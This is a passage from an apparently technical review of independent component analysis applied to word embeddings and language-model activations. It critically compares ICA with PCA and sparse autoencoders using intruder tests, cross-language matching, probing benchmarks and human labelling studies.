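A word embedding is a vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, that represents a word. Programs such as word2vec learn these vectors by predicting which words occur near each other in text, so words with similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors have no privileged basis, so their individual coordinates mean little. Word embeddings are convenient for testing whether independence identifies meaningful directions, because people can judge a component by reading the words that score highest on it.

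### From a table of words to a list of themes

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, trained 300-dimensional word vectors on 17 million words of English text and dropped words that occurred fewer than ten times, which left 47,134. They subtracted the mean of each dimension, whitened the vectors and used FastICA to find the rotation. This gave each word a score on each of 300 components.

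The data points are rows in a table of words, so whether two components are independent depends on which words the table contains and how often each appears. Yamagiwa and colleagues sampled 100,000 rows in proportion to word frequency, then added about 15,000 less common words once each. They chose this weighting after comparing how well the resulting components did on word similarity and analogy tasks.

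Researchers interpreted a component by listing its highest-scoring words. One list includes *cars*, *car* and *ferrari*, and another includes *dishes*, *meat* and *noodles*. Most words score near zero on any given component, and a few high scores represent a word's meaning. *Ferrari* scores high on the components for cars and Italian things, and *kurosawa* on those for film and Japan. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024), *ultraviolet* scores high on components for chemistry, biology, space, spectrum and virology.

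### Grammar from word counts

The idea is older than word2vec. Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010), in *WordICA*, used counts instead of learned vectors. They took 100 words from 4.9 million words of messages on the Connectionists mailing list and counted how often each of 2,000 common words came directly after each of the 100. They added one to each count, took the logarithm, and extracted ten components.

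The highest-scoring words on one component were *will*, *can*, *may*, *should*, *would* and *must*, and on another they were *science*, *university*, *engineering* and *research*. Singular nouns such as *model* and *problem* scored high on one component, and their plurals scored high on both that component and a second one. A less clear component grouped *or* and *and* with *is*, *are*, *have* and *has*, which Honkela and colleagues attributed to using only ten components.

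In a larger experiment, Honkela and colleagues analysed 10,000 words from Project Gutenberg books and compared the components with 58 grammatical categories from a hand-tagged corpus. For each pair of categories, such as adjectives and verbs, they looked for the two components that best aligned each category's words with a separate axis. ICA separated the categories better than singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, with both 20 and 80 components. ICA only rotates the SVD result, so both sets of components contain the same information and the improvement comes entirely from the choice of axes. The researchers attribute this improvement to sparsity.

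### Finding the odd word out

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Independent Components of Word Embeddings Represent Semantic Features*, applied ICA to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors they had trained on a large collection of mostly news text. An annotator read the 50 most extreme words at both ends of every component. For 378 components only one end had a recognisable meaning, for 15 both ends did, and for 119 neither did. When Musil and Mareček reran ICA from a different starting point, most of the components with a meaning reappeared, but most of the others did not. They conclude that the components without a meaning are noise.

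Some themes have little to do with meaning in the usual sense. The top words of one component include Copperfield, Beckham, Letterman, Hasselhoff and Petraeus, all surnames of men named David. Another component groups words used by a single blogger, a connection Musil and Mareček noticed only after searching the corpus for those words. An annotator can miss such a theme, and can also see a theme in a random list of words.

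The word intruder test reduces this risk because it has right and wrong answers. Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced it for topic models in 2009, as described in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). Musil and Mareček showed a judge five words in each question. Four were the top words of one component, and the fifth, the intruder, was a random word from the top 10% of another randomly chosen component. If the component has a clear theme, the intruder should stand out, as *hamster* does among *windows*, *microsoft*, *linux* and *unix*. Testing both ends of 512 components takes 1,024 questions.

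In preliminary results, one judge found the intruder in 475 of 1,024 questions (46%) for ICA and 369 of 1,024 (36%) for the original word2vec dimensions. Guessing would give 20%. If the judge saw the theme in r questions and guessed in the rest, the expected number of correct answers would be r + (1,024 − r)/5, so r is about 338 for ICA and 205 for the original dimensions. The ICA score is low partly because most components have a meaning at only one end. If every component had exactly one readable end, the expected score would be 60%. Three judges all found the intruder in 211 questions, compared with about eight expected from guessing.

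The original dimensions are a weak baseline, since there is little reason to expect them to mean anything. The result shows that ICA's axes are easier to interpret than arbitrary ones, but not that independence is the best criterion for choosing axes.

Musil and Mareček multiplied the scores of two components to find words that combine them. In vectors trained on fiction, multiplying a component for sounds by one for animals gave *growl*, *barking* and *purr*. Multiplying components for countries and sports worked less reliably. Sweden and football gave *Ibrahimovic*, but China and Formula 1 gave *melamine*. *Nakajima* came up for Japan with three sports because three athletes have that name. This shows only that one word can have several features at once. Musil and Mareček take it as a sign that the features are "truly independent", but statistical independence concerns how often each combination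 occurs across the vocabulary.

ICA can also find directions that are strongly non-Gaussian for reasons other than meaning. When Musil and Mareček applied ICA to averaged vectors from the language model BERT, most components grouped words that shared a fragment of spelling.

### Comparing ICA with PCA

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared ICA with other methods using a version of the intruder test without human judges. They divided the average distance between an intruder and a component's top five words by the average distance among those five words. The ratio was 1.57 for ICA, 1.26 for varimax (a rotation method from factor analysis), 1.13 for PCA and 1.04 for symmetric whitening.

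All four methods rotate the same whitened vectors, so the distances between words are identical and only the choice of top words differs. But the ratio tends to be higher for heavy-tailed components, whether or not their top words share a meaning. Suppose the top words all score h on a component and are otherwise unrelated, at a distance D from each other. An intruder that scores zero on the component, and is equally unrelated in other respects, is √(D² + h²) from each of them. The ratio is then √(1 + h²/D²), which grows with h, and ICA is designed to find directions along which some words have a very large h.

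The varimax result also makes it hard to attribute ICA's advantage to independence. On whitened data, varimax amounts to maximising the sum of the scores' fourth powers, as ICA does when it uses kurtosis and the sources have heavy tails. The gap between varimax (1.26) and FastICA (1.57) may therefore reflect FastICA's use of log cosh instead of fourth powers, or a difference in how thoroughly the two algorithms searched. FastICA reached only 1.42 when Yamagiwa and colleagues stopped it after 100 iterations.

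### The same themes in other languages

Comparisons across languages give stronger evidence that the components are not accidental. Yamagiwa and colleagues took fastText embeddings, which others had trained separately for each language, and ran ICA on 50,000 words each of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They then compared the results using dictionaries. For English and Spanish, they correlated the scores of every English component with those of every Spanish one over 11,965 translation pairs, and matched components greedily, starting with the highest correlation.

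The ICA components formed clear pairs, with high correlations within pairs and mostly negligible ones elsewhere. The themes shared within pairs included first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. PCA components matched much less well. Yamagiwa and colleagues found similar matches between fastText and BERT, and between fastText and several image models. One component had high scores for pictures of bottles and beer in the image models, and for *beer*, *bottle* and *wine* in fastText.

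Greedy matching picks the best of many candidates, so it can overstate agreement. Translation is a stricter test. The table gives the percentage of English words for which each method ranked a correct translation first, averaged over five languages. For the last column, Yamagiwa and colleagues first distorted each language's vectors with a different random linear transformation.

| Method | Original vectors | Distorted vectors |
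|---|---|---|
| Linear map fitted to translation pairs | 84.7 | 55.3 |
| Rotation fitted to translation pairs | 85.0 | 18.7 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 |

ICA does far better than PCA. The distortion hardly affects it because an invertible linear transformation of the data leaves the sources unchanged. ICA performs comparably to only one of the fitted methods, the rotation, and only on distorted vectors, although Yamagiwa and colleagues call it comparable to the fitted methods. With the original vectors, ICA finds the right word about one time in five, so the matched components preserve only part of what the languages share. ICA doesn't need a dictionary to find the components, but the researchers needed one to match them.

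### How many components recur

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, measured how many components are reliable. They used the same 300-dimensional fastText embeddings for English, Japanese and Chinese, again with 50,000 words each, and ran ICA ten times per language. They then grouped each language's 3,000 components into 300 clusters by the correlation between their scores. A cluster's quality is the average correlation among its members minus their average correlation with all other components. It is close to 1 when nearly the same component appears in every run.

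Quality exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. By this standard, between a fifth and two fifths of the components are reproducible within each language.

To compare languages, Li and colleagues took the best 118 components from each, including some Japanese and Chinese ones below 0.8. They tested whether components from different languages had related scores on translated words, with the false discovery rate (the expected share of false matches among those reported) and the false positive rate both set at 1%. Of the 354 components, 120 fell into 47 cross-language groups, 26 containing all three languages and 21 containing two. One group joined *boat*, *sail* and *buoy* in English with Japanese words for fishing, fisherman and whaling, and Chinese words for fisherman, sampan and whaling.

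The 1% error rates limit chance matches, but they don't ensure that matched components mean the same thing. With thousands of translated words, a correlation of only 0.15 was enough to count as significant. Li and colleagues therefore asked five people who knew all three languages whether the matched components were similar. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.364, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues read this as fair support for the matches, but kappa measures only how far the judges agreed with each other, so it doesn't show how often they found the components similar.

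### Uncorrelated but still dependent

ICA leaves some dependence between the components of word embeddings, as it does with natural images. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001) note in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis* that the pattern of such dependence can be informative. They measure the dependence by correlating squared scores, which shows whether two components tend to be active together.

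Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, applied this idea to 300-dimensional English word embeddings. For each pair of components with scores Sᵢ and Sⱼ, they calculated

E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²)

averaged over all words. The result is 1 for independent components, although some dependent pairs give 1 as well.

The pair of components for *dna* and *acid* had a value of 2.32, the pair for *greek* and *goddess* 2.00, and the pair for *dishes* and *beer* 1.93, but the *dishes* component and one for statesmen, astronomers and philosophers had a value of 0.99. A common factor that made all of a word's scores larger would raise the value for every pair, so it can't fully explain the higher values.

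A simplified example shows where the high values come from. Suppose two components each score 10 on 1% of a 50,000-word vocabulary and zero on the rest, so each has a variance of about one. If they were independent, about five words would score 10 on both, and the average of Sᵢ²Sⱼ² would be 5 × 10,000/50,000, or 1. If ten words score 10 on both, the average doubles to 2. The five extra words raise the ordinary correlation by only about 0.01, and slightly negative scores on other words can cancel that increase. The components can therefore be exactly uncorrelated and still overlap twice as often as they would by chance.

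In real embeddings, words that score high on two components usually have both meanings. *Ribose* and *deoxyribose* contribute most to the value for *dna* and *acid*, and *Demeter* and *Hephaestus* contribute most to the value for *greek* and *goddess*. English has many words for the chemistry of DNA and many names of Greek gods, so these themes occur together more often than by chance. But Yamagiwa and colleagues found no words with high scores on both their cars and dishes components.

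Oyama and colleagues tested the link with meaning on a larger scale by using the language model GPT-4o mini to compare lists of top words. For each of 100 components, the model chose which of two others was closer in meaning. One had the highest value of E(Sᵢ²Sⱼ²) with the original component, and the other was drawn at random from the lowest 30%. The model chose the strongly dependent component in 69% of comparisons and the weakly dependent one in 27%. With the fifth most dependent component in place of the most dependent, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. Dependence therefore indicates related meaning on average, but not reliably for any single pair.

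Because of this dependence, Comon's theorem does not guarantee that the components match any underlying sources. They may be readable because they are sparse. In the fastText embeddings of all seven languages, every ICA component had positive excess kurtosis, with averages from 16 for Chinese to 130 for English. These values indicate very heavy tails, and the experiments with artificial brain maps showed that ICA can recover sparse sources even when they are clearly dependent. The word studies did not include components that were independent but not sparse, so they cannot show whether independence or sparsity makes the components readable.

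### Readable, but distinct?

The intruder test checks whether a component's top words belong together, but it does not cover the many words with moderate scores. Paulo and Belrose ran a similar test on sparse autoencoder features, using short passages instead of single words. Human judges found the intruder 78% of the time among the strongest examples but 65% of the time overall. A component of word embeddings could likewise have a clear theme among its top words and a vaguer one among words with lower scores.

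The word intruder test also doesn't measure whether components differ in meaning. If two components both listed tennis players, each could pass, because the intruder nearly always comes from an unrelated component. Musil and Mareček's annotator linked 35 of their 512 components to sports. For any one of these, a randomly chosen other component has less than a 7% chance of also being about sports. A test of distinctness would instead take the intruder from the component most strongly dependent on the one being tested. For example, judges might have to pick *ale* out of *dishes*, *sauce*, *fried* and *dish*.

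The components do not seem to be duplicates, since tennis and football are different subjects, but they overlap more than the word "independent" suggests. Researchers have used this overlap to reduce the number of dimensions. When Oyama and colleagues reduced their embeddings to ten dimensions by grouping dependent components, the embeddings scored 0.18 on word similarity tasks, compared with 0.12 for random groups. *SCDTour* (2025) describes a method that can still detect changes in words' meanings after sorting ICA components and merging neighbouring ones.

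Whether a model uses the components is a separate question. Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the few largest scores of each word, set the rest to zero, and tested the resulting vectors on analogies and word similarity. ICA did better on average than the other whitening and rotation methods, so its axes concentrate a word's meaning in fewer scores. But when all the scores are kept, tasks based on inner products give the same result for every rotation of the whitened vectors, so good performance on them is no evidence that ICA's axes have a special role in a model.

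Some recent evidence links components to performance. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, studied 25 models that embed whole texts. They fitted 32 independent components to paired texts, such as English sentences and their French translations, and measured how much the scores differed within each pair. In a model that translated well between the two languages, one component, which marked the language of the text, accounted for most of the difference. A weaker model had no such component. By contrast, the themes that Yamagiwa and colleagues found in separately trained embeddings were shared between languages.

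On an English question-answering task, models tended to score higher if fewer components accounted for the difference between question and answer, with a rank correlation of 0.81. For Bulgarian questions and answers from the web, the correlation was only 0.29. The pattern was clearest with 32 or 64 components and could disappear with many more. These are correlations between models, and a good model might separate languages neatly without relying on that direction for its answers. To test this, researchers would have to change a text's score on the language component and check whether the model's results change.

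## How do independent components of language-model activations compare with sparse autoencoder features?

Unlike a word's embedding, a language model's activation for that word depends on the preceding text as well as the word itself. Researchers usually take these activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. Like the space of word embeddings, the residual stream has no privileged basis, and most researchers now use SAEs to choose the axes. In this field, researchers first used ICA as one of the baselines for evaluating SAEs.

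### The 2023 baseline

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions. They compared the SAE features with ICA components, PCA components, random directions and the coordinate axes. Because people can't read thousands of features, they had other language models do the labelling, using a method that Steven Bills and colleagues had developed:

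1. Record how active the feature is on every token (a word or part of a word) in 64-token passages of web text, and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 passages with the highest activity, show five of them to GPT-4 and ask it to explain when the feature is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the feature's activity on each token of ten more passages, five with high activity and five chosen at random.
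4. Correlate the predictions with the real values. This correlation is the feature's score.

Even SAE features had modest scores. The first five in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The third was active on the letter W and words beginning with it. But over 150 features per method, the SAE's average was far above the others in the early layers. ICA, the best of the alternatives, came close to the SAE in layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage.

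SAEs with fewer than 512 features were about as interpretable as larger ones, so the SAE's advantage did not depend on having more features than dimensions. However, Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA to only about 4 million activations, because it converged slowly, while they trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million. They also tested whether editing a few features could change which name the model used to complete a sentence. This took fewer and smaller edits with SAE features than with PCA components, but they did not include ICA in this test.

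Cunningham and colleagues attributed ICA's relatively good result to its search for non-Gaussian directions. SAE features with heavier-tailed activity tended to have higher scores, but the link was weak. The paper gives the correlation between score and kurtosis as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table.

### Words inside Llama 3

In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) extended their work on word embeddings to the Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They had the model generate about 94 million words of text and collected a vocabulary of 250,000 words from it, so that the words would reflect what the model had learned. They then entered the phrase "The meaning of the word" followed by each word, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 8. For the larger model, this gave 8,192 numbers per word. They used PCA to reduce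 these to 512 and FastICA to rotate the result.

GPT-4o named each component from 30 words at one end of it. More than 20 components stood for particular languages, more than 15 stood for geographical objects such as rivers and islands, and more than 40 were related to computer code. Components could also be combined. Words that scored high on both the musical instruments component and a Russian component included *shostakovich*, *prokofiev* and *balalaika*, and words that scored high on both musical instruments and a numbers component included *quintet* and *trio*.

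GPT-4o will suggest a name for almost any list of words, so names alone are weak evidence. It named one component "Nonsense", although the words it shared with the instruments component were *raag*, *bassoon*, *koor*, *moog* and *veena*. Musil and Mareček did not name PCA components, random directions or SAE features for comparison. They also presented every word in the same short phrase, so their study is closer to work on word embeddings than to a test of how a model represents running text.

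### Networks of neurons

Neuroscientists use ICA to find functional networks, sets of brain regions that tend to be active together. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for similar networks in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. Each layer of these models contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes every token separately. The researchers treated each coordinate of the MLPs' outputs as a neuron, which gave 9,216 neurons in GPT-2, and ran FastICA on their activity over time. Each component gives every neuron a weight, and the neurons with large weights form a network.

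They then switched networks off to test whether the model's accuracy depended on them. GPT-2, trained to sort news articles by topic, was right 86% of the time with every network on. Switching off one network of 36 neurons reduced this to 57%, while switching off another of 72 neurons left it at 85%. Switching off ten networks, which together contained less than 2% of the neurons, reduced accuracy to 56%. Switching off a random 15% of neurons only reduced it to 85%.

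The networks clearly contain neurons that matter, but random neurons are not a sufficient control. If every source has a variance of one, the sum of a neuron's squared weights across all components equals the variance of its output. Choosing neurons with large weights therefore tends to select those whose output varies most, and removing them could do unusual damage even if ICA had grouped them incorrectly. A better control would switch off the same number of high-variance neurons.

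The damage in the larger models was also too general to reveal what a network does. Qwen's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 84% to zero. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model was evidently no longer producing usable answers.

To see whether the networks recur, Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from 100 samples of text and looked for them in 100 other samples. They counted two networks as similar if they shared more than 20% of their combined neurons. Their counts over four kinds of text add up to 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM, the largest model. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models spread their functions across more networks than ten components can capture. The networks might also simply be less stable in those models.

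Other papers have put such networks to practical use. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) describes using them to decide which parts of a model to keep when making it smaller. It applies ICA with neurons as the data points, as brain researchers do with voxels, so independence concerns which neurons belong to which network, not which inputs activate them. *FNF* (2026) describes comparing functional networks to determine whether two models belong to the same family.

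### Making FastICA converge

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that researchers have underestimated ICA. They point out that Cunningham and colleagues used a standard CPU implementation of FastICA, and that such implementations often fail on the activations of modern language models. Liu and Han studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. From each layer of each model, they took one million residual-stream activations at random positions in a mixed text corpus.

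Standard FastICA has two problems with language-model activations. A few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which distort the averages that the algorithm relies on. A few components also keep rotating or oscillating long after the others have settled, and the usual stopping rule requires every component to settle. FastICA met this rule on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers within the iteration limit.

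Liu and Han made three changes. They divided every activation by its own length before subtracting the mean. If a layer failed the strict stopping rule, they accepted it when 95% of its components had settled, and marked the remaining components as unstable. If a layer failed this test too, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16. The first two changes raised the number of layers that passed from 2 to 10.

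| Rule for accepting a GPT-2 layer | Original activations | Activations divided by their length |
|---|---|---|
| All components settled | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| At least 95% settled | 6 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Part of the improvement comes from a more lenient standard, but dividing by length helps even under the strict standard. This may be because it removes a common factor of the kind in Mesters and Zwiernik's model, though it also removes any information the length carried.

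The strict convergence rule tests only whether the search has stopped changing the directions, not whether they are correct. After normalisation, 9 of the 12 layers met the rule with only 1,000 activations per layer, compared with 8 with a million, even though 1,000 activations are far too few to estimate 768 directions reliably. The rule therefore can't replace the reruns on resampled data that Hyvärinen recommends.

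### Heavy tails and short contexts

Liu and Han measured the excess kurtosis of ICA directions, SAE directions and random directions on the same normalised activations. Random directions were close to Gaussian in all three models. SAE directions had clearly heavier tails, and ICA directions had the heaviest. The ICA result mainly confirms that the fitting worked, since ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not measure kurtosis. It suggests that the two methods tend to find similar kinds of direction.

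A component's effective receptive field is the amount of text it needs to become active. It was measured on the passages where the component scored at least half of its maximum. The model was given only the last token of each passage, then the last two, and so on up to 11. The value for each passage was the number of tokens in the shortest piece that brought the component back among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. The component's receptive field is the average of these values over all the passages.

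Components with heavier tails (higher excess kurtosis) generally needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. For example, a GPT-2 component for the word *after* had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed one token, while another, for text that repeats an earlier section heading, had an excess kurtosis of 23 and needed 7.7 tokens on average. Every layer had some components that needed only the current token and others that needed more, and the share needing more was higher in later layers. But the components that needed the longest contexts were often most common in the middle layers.

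This may explain why Cunningham and colleagues found heavy-tailed features easier to interpret. If a single word triggers a component, readers can easily see the pattern in its top examples. It also means a method that searches for heavy tails will favour word detectors, which are easy to describe but reveal little about what the model has computed from the rest of the text.

### What people could label

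To find out how many components people can describe, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each model, excluding any that had not settled. An annotator read the strongest examples of each component and proposed a label. The annotator then wrote sentences that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label until it predicted the results.

One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game, but only 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. Comparing sentences this way is a stricter test of a label than reading a list of the component's top words, because it can show that the label is wrong.

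| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a usable label. More than a third of the labels described particular words, and others described phrases, grammatical constructions, subjects such as immigration policy, or repetition. A second annotator wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged that the results fully supported 121 of them and partly supported the other six. This annotator had seen the original labels, so the check was not blind.

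In the audit's full list, label confidence also follows kurtosis closely. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and of these, only one received a high-confidence label, three had low confidence and six were unclear. The components closest to Gaussian may be left-over directions with little structure, like the noise components that Musil and Mareček found in word embeddings. However, the annotators' software displayed each component's kurtosis, which could have influenced their confidence.

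The most serious gap is that Liu and Han had only ICA components labelled, with no PCA components, random directions or SAE features for comparison. An annotator who can keep revising a label might find one for many random directions too. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used neurons and random directions as baselines in a test where one language model named a feature and a second had to use the name to pick out the passages where the feature was active. Among features chosen to help predict whether clinical trials would be completed, 46% of the SAE features passed, but so did 25% of the neurons and 20% of the random directions. In a harder version, the figures were 25%, 7% and 4% respectively. The success rate of Liu and Han's annotators, 142 out of 150, can't be compared with these figures because the tests differ.

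The labels don't show that the components are distinct either. Liu and Han listed the five strongest components for the word *bank* in several layers of each model. In both layer 3 of Qwen and layer 12 of Gemma, two of the five were labeled "Repetition", though they might respond to different kinds of repetition.

The *bank* example shows how labelled components can help us follow how a model interprets a sentence. One passage mentions "a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a bank of earth". At the second *bank*, the strongest components in GPT-2's later layers still included ones for finance and investment. This is expected, because the model had not yet processed "of earth" and the preceding words suggested the financial meaning.

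### Sparse probing

Liu and Han also compared ICA with SAEs on two tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Sparse probing tests whether a few features' scores are enough to recognise a concept, such as world news. The test averages each feature's activity over each article and selects the k features whose averages differ most between world news and other articles. A simple linear classifier is then trained to recognise world news from these k features alone, and the test measures its accuracy on new articles.

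SAE features are never negative, so Liu and Han split each ICA or PCA component into a positive and a negative half. They averaged the results over eight sets of texts and two layers per model. ICA was competitive with publicly available SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. It also beat inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA), a sparse method that needs much less training than an SAE. In layer 12 of Gemma, ICA beat small Matryoshka SAEs, a newer type, so reducing the size of an SAE was not enough to match ICA.

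When ICA and PCA both keep all dimensions, they differ essentially only in their choice of axes, as in the comparisons on word embeddings. ICA gives better results with a few scores, so its axes concentrate information about these concepts. As in the dispute about brain scans, the reason could be that the scores are sparse rather than independent, and Liu and Han present non-Gaussianity, not independence, as the useful signal.

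### Targeted probe perturbation

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether removing a few features erases one concept without disturbing others. It uses a separate classifier for each class, such as world news, sport and business. For one target class, the test sets the N most closely associated features to zero and rebuilds the activations. The score is the damage to the target classifier minus the average damage to the others, so it is high only if the removal is selective.

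ICA scored higher than the public SAEs in all three models when N was small or moderate. It quickly damaged the target classifier and did comparatively little harm to the others. At larger N, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes scored higher.

The same N is a larger fraction of the ICA components than of the SAE features. Ten components are about 0.4% of Gemma's 2,304, but ten features are only 0.06% of an SAE with 16,384. If a concept is divided among several SAE features, removing the same number will erase less of it. ICA's low damage to other classes still counts in its favour, but Liu and Han did not test PCA or random directions this way, so we can't tell whether ICA's success comes from its particular axes or from having a small set of directions.

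### How far to trust the benchmarks

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench a few weeks before Liu and Han published their results. He tested the benchmarks on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and measured their quality by how closely their directions matched the known ones. A good benchmark should rank the SAEs in the same order as this measure does.

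The table gives the rank correlations between benchmark score and real quality. The SAEs had room for only the most common features, so Chanin also ran each benchmark on rarer features as a control. The correlation for these rarer features should be near zero.

| Test | Common features | Rare features (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 score | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 4 scores | 0.76 | 0.23 |
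| Sparse probing, 16 scores | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, 10 features removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 100 features removed | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well, but TPP scores track the control more closely than the features they are supposed to measure. When ten features are removed, TPP's correlation with real quality is nearly zero, and ICA had its advantage when few features were removed. On real language models, TPP scores for 500 features fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better. When TPP was repeated on the same SAE with 50 features and new random seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 23% of their mean, compared with 0.3% for sparse probing with five scores.

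Chanin recommends not using TPP. Liu and Han cite his audit and advise against interpreting TPP on its own, but they still count the TPP result as evidence that ICA components are useful. Chanin tested only SAEs, so his correlations may not apply exactly to ICA, but there is little reason to think that a test that does a poor job of ranking SAEs would reliably compare them with other methods.

Sparse probing has its own limits. When probes used 16 scores, nearly all of Chanin's SAEs were more than 99% accurate on single common features, although their real quality varied widely. For probes that use one score, he estimates that two results from the default test must differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the difference to be reliable. The most dependable version he found uses 113 sets of texts, but Liu and Han used the default sets. A small difference in their results would therefore mean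 little in either direction, so "competitive" is about the strongest conclusion the results can support.

Chanin also cites work by Anton Korznikov and colleagues in which random-feature baselines matched trained SAEs on sparse probing, automatic labelling and causal editing. If that holds generally, matching an SAE on these tests is weak evidence for a method. In *SAE-Audit*, however, SAE features clearly beat random directions, so whether SAEs outperform random baselines seems to depend on the test and on how the baseline is built.

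### How much the directions overlap

ICA and SAEs do similarly well in sparse probing, so they might be finding the same directions. To check, Liu and Han matched each ICA component to the direction in the same layer's public SAE that had the largest absolute cosine similarity with it. A value of 1 means that the two lie along the same line. Most components had a moderate match, some had a close one, and others had almost none.

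In the labelled samples, the median cosine between a component and its closest SAE feature was 0.44 in GPT-2, 0.43 in Gemma and 0.42 in Qwen. These values are far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given component. But at a cosine of 0.43, the SAE direction accounts for only 0.43², or 18%, of the component's squared length.

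For a few components, Liu and Han also checked whether the nearest SAE feature was active where the component was strongest. It was active for the best and median matches in each model and inactive for the worst. The component for *after* had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with its nearest SAE feature, but that feature was the most active one in the SAE where the component was strongest. Directions that are only moderately similar can therefore respond to the same word.

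The two methods also seem to differ in how long their components stay active. In a sentence about depositing a cheque, the main SAE features mostly peaked at one word or a short group of words. Some ICA components remained active over *bank*, *deposit*, *check*, *withdraw* and *cash*. The sparsity penalty on SAEs makes this difference plausible, but Liu and Han illustrate it with only one sentence per model.

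Close matches between components and SAE features can help correct their labels. A Gemma component labelled "female-centered narrative" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with an SAE feature that the public database Neuronpedia lists as "positive affirmations and encouragement". The SAE feature's activity was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who loves books, travel and beauty, 77 when the sentence was about a man with the same interests, and 41 when the man loved cars, football and video games instead. Liu and Han take this as support for their label, but changing the interests reduced the activity more than changing the person's sex did, so their label is incomplete too.

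### Compactness and its price

ICA's practical advantage is that it needs far less data. Liu and Han used a million activations per layer, while each SAE in Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. It is therefore feasible to run ICA on a new model or a specialised collection of texts for which no SAE exists.

A drawback of ICA is that it can find at most one component per dimension, and in difficult layers Liu and Han's procedure returned even fewer. Their later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, contains all 2,304 components for each of Gemma's 26 layers. But it lists exactly 50 FastICA iterations for every layer, which suggests the search stopped at a fixed limit, whether or not the components had converged.

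Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are not clearly more repeatable than independent components. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when an SAE is retrained from a different random start. A fair comparison would measure the repeatability of both methods this way and label their components blind under a single protocol.

Barez and colleagues reviewed this evidence in November 2026. They recommend ICA when the sources are independent, but doubt that language-model activations have independent sources or no more sources than dimensions. They accept that Liu and Han obtained results comparable to those of SAEs, and leave open whether ICA is mainly a simple baseline or could be improved substantially. Liu and Han regard ICA as a quick first look at a model before training an SAE. Their list of *Future projects* includes a hybrid that would combine ICA's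 compact set of non-Gaussian directions with an SAE's larger dictionary.

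## What happens when the concepts to be found are correlated?

Tall people tend to be heavy, so accurate scores for height and weight are correlated. PCA, ICA and pairwise mean independence all require uncorrelated scores, so they rule out the accurate ones.

Suppose height h and weight w both have variance one and a correlation of 0.8. Then (h + w)/√2, which measures overall size, and (h − w)/√2, which measures slimness, have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and are uncorrelated. If h and w are jointly Gaussian, size and slimness are also independent, so they meet both the decorrelation and independence criteria, while height and weight meet neither.

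Most of the evidence on how much correlation between concepts matters comes from image networks. Researchers can generate images from known sources, set how strongly those sources are correlated, and check whether a method recovers them.

### Training a network to have independent scores

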